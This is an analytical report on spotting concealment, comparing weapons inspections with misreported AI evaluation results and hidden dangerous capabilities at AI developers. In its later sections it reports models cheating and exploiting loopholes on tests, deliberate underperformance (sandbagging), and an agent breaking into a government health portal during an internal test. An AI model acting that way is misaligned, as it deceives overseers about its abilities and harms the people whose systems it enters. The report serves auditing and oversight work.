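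The ratings roughly correspond to the ratio that measures the strength of a fraud sign. Suppose that 2% of countries have a secret enrichment plant, and that strong indicators are 50 times as common in those countries as in others, medium ones 5 times and weak ones 1.5 times. Finding one strong indicator raises the chance of a plant to about 51%, one medium indicator to about 9% and one weak indicator to about 3%. Three independent weak indicators raise it to about 6%, which is less than one medium indicator does.

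The ratings come from expert knowledge of the technology, since there are far too few secret programmes to measure the rates. As with rare signs of fraud, finding none gives little reassurance, because Iraq's magnets became evidence only once inspectors saw them. Inspectors have to fill this gap through access to sites and accounting for material. The lesson of 1991 is that they should account for the inputs a hidden programme needs, starting from the mine rather than the owner's list of sites. Computing power may be such an input for AI.

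### The false alarm of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, so for nearly four years foreign governments had to rely mostly on indirect signs. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint assessment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical weapons stocks in 1991. It found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme.

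Most of the signs were real observations with innocent explanations. The table draws on the main official inquiries: the Iraq Survey Group, the US Senate's intelligence committee (2004) and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005).

| Sign | How most US analysts read it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes | Parts for uranium centrifuges | Bodies for artillery rockets, bought secretly because of UN sanctions |
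| Tanker trucks at ammunition depots | Decontamination vehicles for chemical weapons | Water or fire trucks |
| More activity at the depots in satellite images | Iraq was moving chemical weapons | American satellites were photographing the depots more often |
| No complete records of destroyed weapons | Iraq still had the weapons | Iraq had destroyed them in secret and kept poor records |

The tubes were the most important physical evidence for a nuclear programme. Specialists at the US Department of Energy argued at the time that the tubes' dimensions suited rockets better than centrifuges. Iraq already had a rocket that used tubes of the same size and alloy. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons wrongly advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, and most agencies accepted the centrifuge theory.

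Invented figures can show how much discarding an innocent explanation distorts an estimate. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that Iraq is enriching uranium, and thinks a country doing so has a 30% chance of buying such tubes. If the analyst forgets about rockets and puts the chance of the purchase without enrichment at 1%, the tubes raise the probability of enrichment to 88%. If Iraq's rocket programme makes the purchase 25% likely even without enrichment, the tubes raise that probability only to 23%. The false-alarm rate depends on the innocent explanation, so an analyst who leaves it out has in effect assumed that the rate is close to zero.

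Analysts also built conclusions on earlier conclusions without carrying the doubts forward, which the Senate committee called layering. If each of three steps in an argument has a 70% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only 34%. The Silberman-Robb commission found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof. They took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, so no observation could count in Iraq's favour.

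The 1991 miss contributed to this. A British inquiry led by Lord Butler reported in 2004 that analysts assessing Iraq had tended to overreact to earlier errors. Having underestimated a hidden programme, they were reluctant to do so again. Any organisation that tightens its checklist after a scandal also risks overreacting, especially if it measures only the problems it missed.

Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and obstructed their work, so it was reasonable to suspect concealment and to search. But Iraq also had other reasons for secrecy, including its fear of appearing weak to Iran, so its behaviour could not show whether the weapons existed.

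The IAEA did better once its inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could look for themselves. By early March 2003, they had found no sign that the nuclear programme had resumed. They visited rocket factories, examined the designs and found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. They also showed that the documents supposedly recording Iraq's attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged. In any case, Iraq already had hundreds of tonnes of unenriched uranium at Tuwaitha, which the agency had sealed and could check.

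A checklist can build this in by listing, beside each sign, the most likely innocent explanation and an observation that would show whether that explanation is correct. For the tubes, the entry would read "also fits artillery rockets; compare with rocket designs and visit the factory". If the assessor cannot make the observation, the sign stays on the list as ambiguous, with the weight it had before anyone argued about it.

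## Signs that AI evaluation results have been misreported

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. In the launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta claimed that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores. The score put Llama 4 in second place, but the experimental version was not the one people could download.

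Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, noticed that the version of Maverick scored on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. VentureBeat reported that Meta's download site compared Maverick with other models using the score of a version "optimized for conversationality". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators agreed that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and then scored the downloadable version. According to AiNews, it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

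Presentation explains some of the original score. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when the site adjusted for length and formatting. Switching to the released version had a much larger effect.

Meta replied that it often tries different variants. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, also denied a more serious allegation from an unverified forum post, that managers had suggested mixing test questions into the training data. He said the model's quality was uneven because the services running it needed a few days to fix their software. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Although LeCun was leaving to start his own company and criticised Meta on several counts,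 his account fits what outsiders had already found, but it does not support the allegation about test questions.

### The best of 27 variants

Meta had also tested many other versions on the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million comparisons and found that some companies could test several models privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on a separate image leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

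Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected result even when the models are identical, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

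The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. This is true, but that random variation is why picking the higher score gives an advantage. Arena put the advantage at only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a much larger advantage, although their paper inconsistently gives it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

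Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical objection to the simulation, assumes that the variants are identical, so their scores differ only by luck. Singh and colleagues allow the variants to differ in quality. If the scores of 27 variants follow a bell curve, the best should be about 10 points above the average when the standard deviation is 5 points, and about 60 points above when it is 30.

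When the variants really differ, the winner is better at pleasing voters, and Arena thinks it is good that companies can identify that variant. But a company that submits 27 variants still has an advantage over one that submits a single model, and readers who see only the published score can't tell how many were submitted. Willison was disappointed that Arena's reply did not address this.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on the leaderboard's reputation. Arena also disputes that the practice was secret, since it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and says the practice was open to any company.

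Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, would make the Llama 4 episode harder to repeat. A company that wants a score before its model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the company does not release that model. Companies may still test several variants privately and see the results before anyone else.

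### A mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions on which most rival models scored around 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, evaluated the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, gives two innocent explanations: OpenAI had tested a pre-release version, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. Dataconomy (2025) adds that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said the higher score required "aggressive test-time compute settings", which give the model more computing power for each question. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports independent support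 for the first explanation: the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview. The 25% was therefore probably a real result, but for a version and an amount of computing power that ordinary users did not get.

By January 2025 OpenAI was also facing what Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" over who had paid for the FrontierMath test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to nearly all the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before launching the test in November 2024 and received permission before the o3 announcement, but it did not then explain who owned the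 problems or had access to them.

OpenAI denied using FrontierMath problems to develop o3. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on them, according to the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on a separate set of problems. Epoch was preparing 50 of these, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

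### Misreporting, undisclosed choices and corrections

Meta advertised a score that did not come from the downloadable model. It disclosed part of this with the words "experimental chat version", but a customer comparing models could easily have missed them, so the result was misleading about what Meta had tested. LeCun's remark is the main evidence that this was deliberate.

Meta and OpenAI did not disclose facts that readers needed to interpret the scores: Meta's private variants and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. These omissions did not make any published number false, and they do not prove an intention to deceive. Epoch shares responsibility for not disclosing OpenAI's access.

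Honest corrections can look much like attempts to make a product seem better than it is. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and then changed several of the scores in its announcement. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. In the table, Sol is OpenAI's earlier model and Fable 5.1 is its rival Anthropic's. The hallucination rate measures how often a model states invented information as fact, so lower is better.

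| Reported figure | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimates, and that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and set-up. Some changes helped rivals. For example, Fable 5.1's score on a health test rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. Astra's own scores also rose slightly on a coding test and a reasoning test.

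All three changes to Astra's scores that Forlini describes initially favoured it. If honest corrections are equally likely in either direction, this would happen 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so the pattern doesn't prove much. OpenAI also reversed the most flattering change within about a day. The announcement did not include the test runs behind each figure, which would show whether staff had fixed mistakes or looked for better numbers.

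### How much a disclosed choice can change a score

A tester can disclose every choice and still leave readers unsure how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its 50% time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Sol often cheated by breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes in the tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

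The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. R&D World gives the three figures.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester leaves out the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that excluding cheating from METR's results also discarded data from some of the most informative tasks. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. If it had published only one, that figure could have badly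 misled readers even though it was calculated correctly.

How a developer scores cheating matters much less for models that rarely cheat. In tests by the company Gray Swan across 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If a model cheats often, its score means little unless the developer explains how it treated cheating.

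The test set-up can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model works out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that presents the game to it and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. Testing with the second harness also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

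TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none. This was 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. The harness therefore affected the score far more than reasoning effort did.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for using the more generous harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official set-up understated its models, because GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning. A customer who uses similar software may care most about the higher score. But many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the generous harness with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. TNW admitted that it had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is between their scores in the standard harness, where Astra's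 62.7% was still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

### Ten signs of misreported results

Most of the signs below come from the cases above. Two of the others come from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It cites earlier reviews that found system cards in which readers could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or weak elicitation, or in which developers had tested only models with safeguards on.

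Each entry includes an innocent explanation for the warning sign and a record that would show whether that explanation is true. Inspectors could have checked the innocent explanation for Iraq's aluminium tubes in the same way.

| Sign | Source case | Innocent explanation | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested version differs from the released one | Llama 4; o3 | The developer kept working on the model | Version identifiers and a test of the released model |
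| The developer does not report how many variants or attempts it tried | Meta's private variants | Routine testing during development | A log of every run, kept by the test's operator |
| Only the best score appears | Astra's launch scores | The developer wants to show the model's full ability | Scores from every run at every setting |
| The compared models had different set-ups | Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% | Nobody had tested both in the same set-up | A new test of both in one set-up |
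| Published scores change without explanation | Astra's launch scores | Late corrections | Dated changes with the runs behind them |
| The developer had the questions or answers | FrontierMath | It paid for the test to guide its own research | A score on questions with secret answers |
| Testers made little effort on dangerous tasks | Reviews cited by McCaslin and colleagues | Too little time or expertise | Prompts, tools and attempts, plus an outside retest |
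| Safeguards stayed on during a capability test | Reviews cited by McCaslin and colleagues | The developer was testing the product as customers would use it | The same test with safeguards off |
| The system card is late, missing or omits basic details | Astra's hallucination test | A rushed launch or a security concern | The internal test report, dated before release |
| Outsiders cannot see transcripts | Medical trials without patients' records | Privacy, trade secrets or dangerous content | Transcripts of tasks that an outsider chooses at random |

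The system-card entry comes from two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy. They told Forlini that OpenAI's card for Astra gave barely any details of its internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. That number matters because a fall from 4.2% to 2% means 11 fewer errors in 500 questions, but only about one fewer in 50.

Testing with safeguards on can hide most of a dangerous capability. If a model can answer 70% of the questions in a weapons test but refuses 80% of them, regardless of which ones it can answer, it will score only 14%. Its score could rise to 70% if users found a way around the refusals. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, so developers can make it possible to check for this problem. Low effort by the testers is harder to rule out, because they could always have tried another method. The model may also underperform deliberately,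 which is one form of sandbagging.

Transcripts show what the model did on each task, so they can support or contradict several of the other signs. In medicine, Carlisle found far more false data when he had patients' records than when he had only the published paper. METR also had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

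#### Using the list

The first six signs matter most where a developer wants a high score, while weak effort and active safeguards matter most where it wants a low one. Comparing tests within a single system card may reveal the most. For example, a developer might report the best of 50 attempts on coding tests but a single attempt on weapons tests. Each choice might have a good reason, but lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the single attempt when the developer evidently had time for 50 on coding.

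Astra's launch showed three warning signs. The announcement had a disclaimer that scores were "the maximum at any effort", some scores changed without a public explanation, and the system card lacked basic details about one test. News coverage showed a fourth sign by comparing scores from different harnesses, but the assessor should not count this against OpenAI without checking what the company itself had compared.

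The assessor would then request the matching records. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize has already provided outside evidence by running its own test and getting 99.9%, almost exactly the figure OpenAI had published. For the hallucination rate, the assessor would need the number of questions, every test run, and the reason for each change. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are common and that he wants companies to explain them. If OpenAI could show that 4.2% and 2% came from different but legitimate set-ups, the assessor could rule out that warning sign. If it had run the test many times and published the lowest rate, the concern would be justified even though it later restored the higher rate.

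Several of these signs may be too common to be useful on their own. A company racing to release a product is likely to leave out details and report its best scores whether or not it has anything to hide. Nobody has measured how often each sign appears at honest developers, so for now the list can only help people decide which records to request.

### What complete reporting can prove

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups to develop STREAM. It covers six subjects.

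| Subject | Examples of what a system card should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which dangerous ability the test measures, and what score would rule it in or out |
| Test and scoring | Number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and methods used to bring out its abilities |
| Model's performance | Average and maximum scores, number of runs, and margin of error |
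| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why such a comparison was not feasible |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and who disagreed |

These questions address many of the signs in the list. A developer that reports the exact model version and the average score has less room to substitute a different version, as happened with Llama 4, or to present a lucky best attempt as typical. STREAM also asks what results would have disproved the developer's conclusion and whether the developer wrote this down before testing. A developer that records in advance that a score of 60% on a weapons test requires extra safeguards can't quietly raise the threshold to 70% after the model scores 65%.

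Some details could help people misuse a model, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. They also provide a three-page template, since developers often write system cards under great time pressure. STREAM currently covers only chemical and biological tests that use fixed sets of questions, but the team expects it could be adapted fairly easily to other subjects.

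A system card can meet every STREAM requirement and still be misleading, because STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could accurately describe a test that is far too easy or an automatic grader that accepts blank answers. A developer could also lie, and a card that falsely reports an average of 12% over ten runs looks just as complete as a truthful one. Parmalat's false answer to investors about where it held its cash was also specific.

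Detailed reporting makes lies easier to expose. A statement that "the model showed limited capability" gives an auditor little to check. If the developer claims ten runs of 50 questions with an average score of 12%, there should be 500 transcripts, about 60 of them with correct answers. The auditor can count them and regrade a random sample. A dishonest developer would have to delete or forge transcripts to match the claim, and the auditor might discover this from its staff or computer logs.

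Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company chose. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, because updates to a model or its software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. This would help with models that change between testing and release, but only if the auditor learns about the change.

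### Leaked test questions

A test overstates a model's ability if its questions were in the model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, where many tests are public. It can also be deliberate. The unverified post about Llama 4 alleged this, and Meta denied it.

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen the test questions is to search its training data for them. Usually only the developer can do this, and a search for exact wording will miss translated or reworded copies. An outsider can instead give the model the first half of a long question and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the rest word for word, including arbitrary names and numbers, it has almost certainly seen the question before. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the question is new to it, because a model may have learned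 the answer without being able to recite the question.

Testers can also compare a model's score on problems whose solutions its developer has with its score on secret problems, as Epoch planned for FrontierMath. With 50 secret problems, this comparison can reveal a large effect of having the solutions but not a small one. Suppose a model solves 25% of the exposed problems. If access to the solutions made no difference and the secret problems were equally difficult, it should solve about 12 or 13 of the 50. It would solve five or fewer less than 1% of the time, so a score of 10% would be hard to attribute to chance. But it would solve ten or fewer about 26% of the time, so a drop to 20% could easily be chance.

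A lower score on the secret questions could also mean that they are harder. Testers can check this by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If the older model shows the same drop, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

Training a model on questions similar to those in a test can raise its score even if none of the test questions leak. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions resembling those on Arena's leaderboard. When 70% of the training mixture came from the leaderboard, the share of comparisons the model won rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how much scores from human voters would rise. Even so, in a case like this the score would exaggerate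 the model's general ability, and a search for leaked questions could find nothing.

A developer that wants to hide a leak can defeat most of these checks. It can reword the questions before training to prevent an exact match, and train the model not to recite them. It may also be able to collect secret questions when outsiders send them to a model running on the developer's computers. OpenAI was due to receive the text of the 50 secret FrontierMath problems, so a dishonest company in its position could have paid mathematicians to solve them.

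Test questions are safest when an outsider writes them after the model version is fixed and uses them only once. They are expensive because experts have to write a new set for every release, and they measure the model's current ability but don't show why it did so well on the old test. To find out whether the developer trained on the old test, an auditor would need the complete training data, and the developer could withhold the incriminating files.

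## Signs that an AI developer is hiding a dangerous capability

Outsiders can compare a misreported test score with the result of their own test because the score is public. When a developer says nothing about a dangerous capability, outsiders have no claim to check and may not even know that the model exists.

The public may be unaware of a capability for three reasons. The examples in the table concern a model that can break into well-protected computer networks.

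| Situation | Example | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows and does not tell | Staff discover the ability, and managers leave it out of the system card | Test results, messages and meeting notes |
| The developer avoids finding out | Managers cancel the test because a bad result would delay the release | Test plans and budgets, including requests that managers refused |
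| The model underperforms, so nobody knows | The model fails the test but could break into a real network | The model's own behaviour |

An investigator who read every company message could prove that managers knew about the capability. It is harder to prove that they avoided finding out, because no developer can test for everything. A missing test is more suspicious if staff proposed it, it was cheap, and managers rejected it without a technical reason. If the model underperforms on a test without anyone causing it to, the company's records may contain nothing incriminating, because staff believe the low score.

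A developer may also honestly not know what its AI is doing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, were attacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Auditors could draw their warning signs from dozens of proven frauds. The signs in this section come from near cases and from analogy with audits and weapons inspections, not from proven cases in which an AI developer knowingly hid a capability. As a result, nobody knows how many hidden capabilities they would catch or how often they appear at honest developers.

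### Two disclosures in one summer

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, drawn mostly from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

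| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
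| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for about 29 days before it told the agency. (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, which may be a difference in time zones.) The data included internal files and unpublished statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

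OpenAI reported the breach itself, so this was not a successful concealment. In an email, the company said that one of its models had found the way in, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the email. The agency had its own server logs, much as Bank of America had its own records of Parmalat's supposed account, but outside records only help if someone knows to look at them.

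The delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Kwon told the inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI later did this when another agent improperly accessed a system in New South Wales, notifying the state government within 48 hours. It was easier to give notice in that case because OpenAI had begun monitoring its agents in real time, whereas it found the Medicare breach by searching old records.

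A dated log of what OpenAI's staff established between 12 August and 10 September would show whether the explanation is true. If they had confirmed the main facts by mid-August and someone then held back the email for four weeks, the delay would look like concealment. The response would look slow but honest if they were still reconstructing the agent's actions in September. The choice of email address also has an innocent explanation, because security researchers use such addresses to report software flaws.

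The government was responsible for some of the silence after 10 September. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. An outsider who knew only that nobody had announced the breach could have blamed the wrong organisation.

OpenAI was much quicker to speak about its model Astra. In early August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had not finished testing and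 described its assessment as preliminary. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026), the company said it was sharing the finding to be transparent with the public and safety and security specialists.

OpenAI had announced its concerns about Astra by 8 August, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. One difference is that the Astra finding had no victim and also advertised a powerful product, while the Medicare breach involved a foreign government and a possible criminal offence. An assessor should therefore not assume that a developer who is open about a model's capabilities will also be open about its past actions.

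The Astra statement was more than advertising, however. OpenAI said it had paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. A developer that only wanted attention could have skipped these steps.

Australia's government has since announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. Companies do not have this duty yet. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations the government accepted in November only ask officials to consider time limits for reporting.

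### Models that only the developer uses

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of public models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why internal models deserve separate attention.

Developers usually use their most capable model internally for weeks or months before the public can use it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. During those six weeks, a checklist based on Anthropic's public models would have missed Mythos Preview.

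Internal models can also do more damage than released ones, because staff may use versions without safety filters and give them access to the company's code, its training systems and the tests that are supposed to detect dangerous behaviour. As models take over more AI research, a company may also prefer to keep its best model to itself so that rivals cannot benefit. That would widen the gap between what the public knows and what the company has, even if nobody meant to hide a danger.

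Internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI paused staff access to a model that could work for long periods on open-ended problems, including mathematical research. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored internal use had exposed behaviour that the company's existing tests had not. OpenAI added new tests before restoring limited access. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have seen only the results of tests that the company knew were inadequate.

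#### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers internal use in four ways, according to Delaney and colleagues:

- Developers of the most advanced models must publish a plan that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They may redact it where necessary.
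- They must review whether their safeguards are adequate before using such a model extensively inside the company.
- They must report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.
- They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or seriously injured.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same wording on internal use. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model, including to develop or test other models.

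If the 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the breach may not have counted as a critical safety incident, and a report to California might not have reached Australia.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their plans but sets no minimum standard for those plans, and it gives developers considerable freedom over what their regular reports contain. Delaney and colleagues propose filling this gap with a standard internal-use risk report, which a developer would write whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report would cover the threats of a model misbehaving and of an employee misusing or stealing a model. For each threat, it would describe the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, a grouping close to the fraud triangle.

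| | Examples for a misbehaving model | Examples for a dishonest employee |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Test scores; how much the model contributes to real research | How much more the model helps than public ones |
| Motive | Behaviour in staged temptations; logs of past misbehaviour | Staff vetting; records of security violations |
| Opportunity | What staff use the model for and what it can access | How many people have each level of access |

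The table does not account for dishonest managers. The developer writes the report, so a company that wanted to hide a model could leave it out, as Iraq left its secret plants out of its declarations. The proposal is still useful to an outside assessor, because a false report would have to match usage logs, access records and the memories of everyone who worked with the model.

### Six signs and how to settle them

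The first five signs below are mostly analogies with the signs that auditors and weapons inspectors use. The sixth comes from the Medicare case.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The models a developer has disclosed do not explain its computing use | Failed training runs, small experiments or a rise in customers | Usage logs for each group of chips, matched with suppliers' bills |
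| Staff rely on a model for harder work than its published tests suggest it can do | People check and repair its output | Logs and access permissions, plus a new test based on the actual work |
| The developer rewrites a danger threshold shortly before a release | New research, or an old threshold that nobody could measure | Dated drafts, and the test results managers had seen by each date |
| Outside testers get little time or a narrow task | A release deadline or a security concern | The date the model was ready, the testers' requests and the replies |
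| Safety staff leave or may not speak freely | Ordinary turnover; protection of trade secrets | Confidential interviews and the terms of exit agreements |
| The developer reports an incident late or through a minor channel | Staff needed time to confirm the facts | A dated log of what they knew and who decided to wait |

The first two signs mainly suggest that the developer knows more than it has disclosed. Limits on outside testers could also mean that it doesn't want to find out what the model can do. The six signs are little help in detecting a model that underperforms on tests without the developer's involvement, although heavy internal reliance on the model may expose a gap between its test scores and its real ability.

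#### Suspicious timing

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows why timing alone proves little. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, is dated 24 February, the same day Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's staff. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

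An assessor comparing those two dates would have good reason to ask about them. But a company is likely to spend months rewriting such a policy, and may have decided on the changes before it knew what the model could do. Outsiders know when internal use began only because Anthropic published the date in its system card, which counts against an attempt to hide the overlap. Drafts of the policy from before and after the model's first tests would be the best evidence. If the pledge disappeared from the drafts soon after an alarming result, the innocent explanation would be much weaker.

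#### Time and scope for outside testers

METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before OpenAI released it. Whether that is short depends partly on how long OpenAI had been using the model internally. If it had used the model for six months before release, it could easily have started the outside test earlier, but if it had used it for only four weeks, the whole process was rushed, which is also a problem but not much of a sign of concealment.

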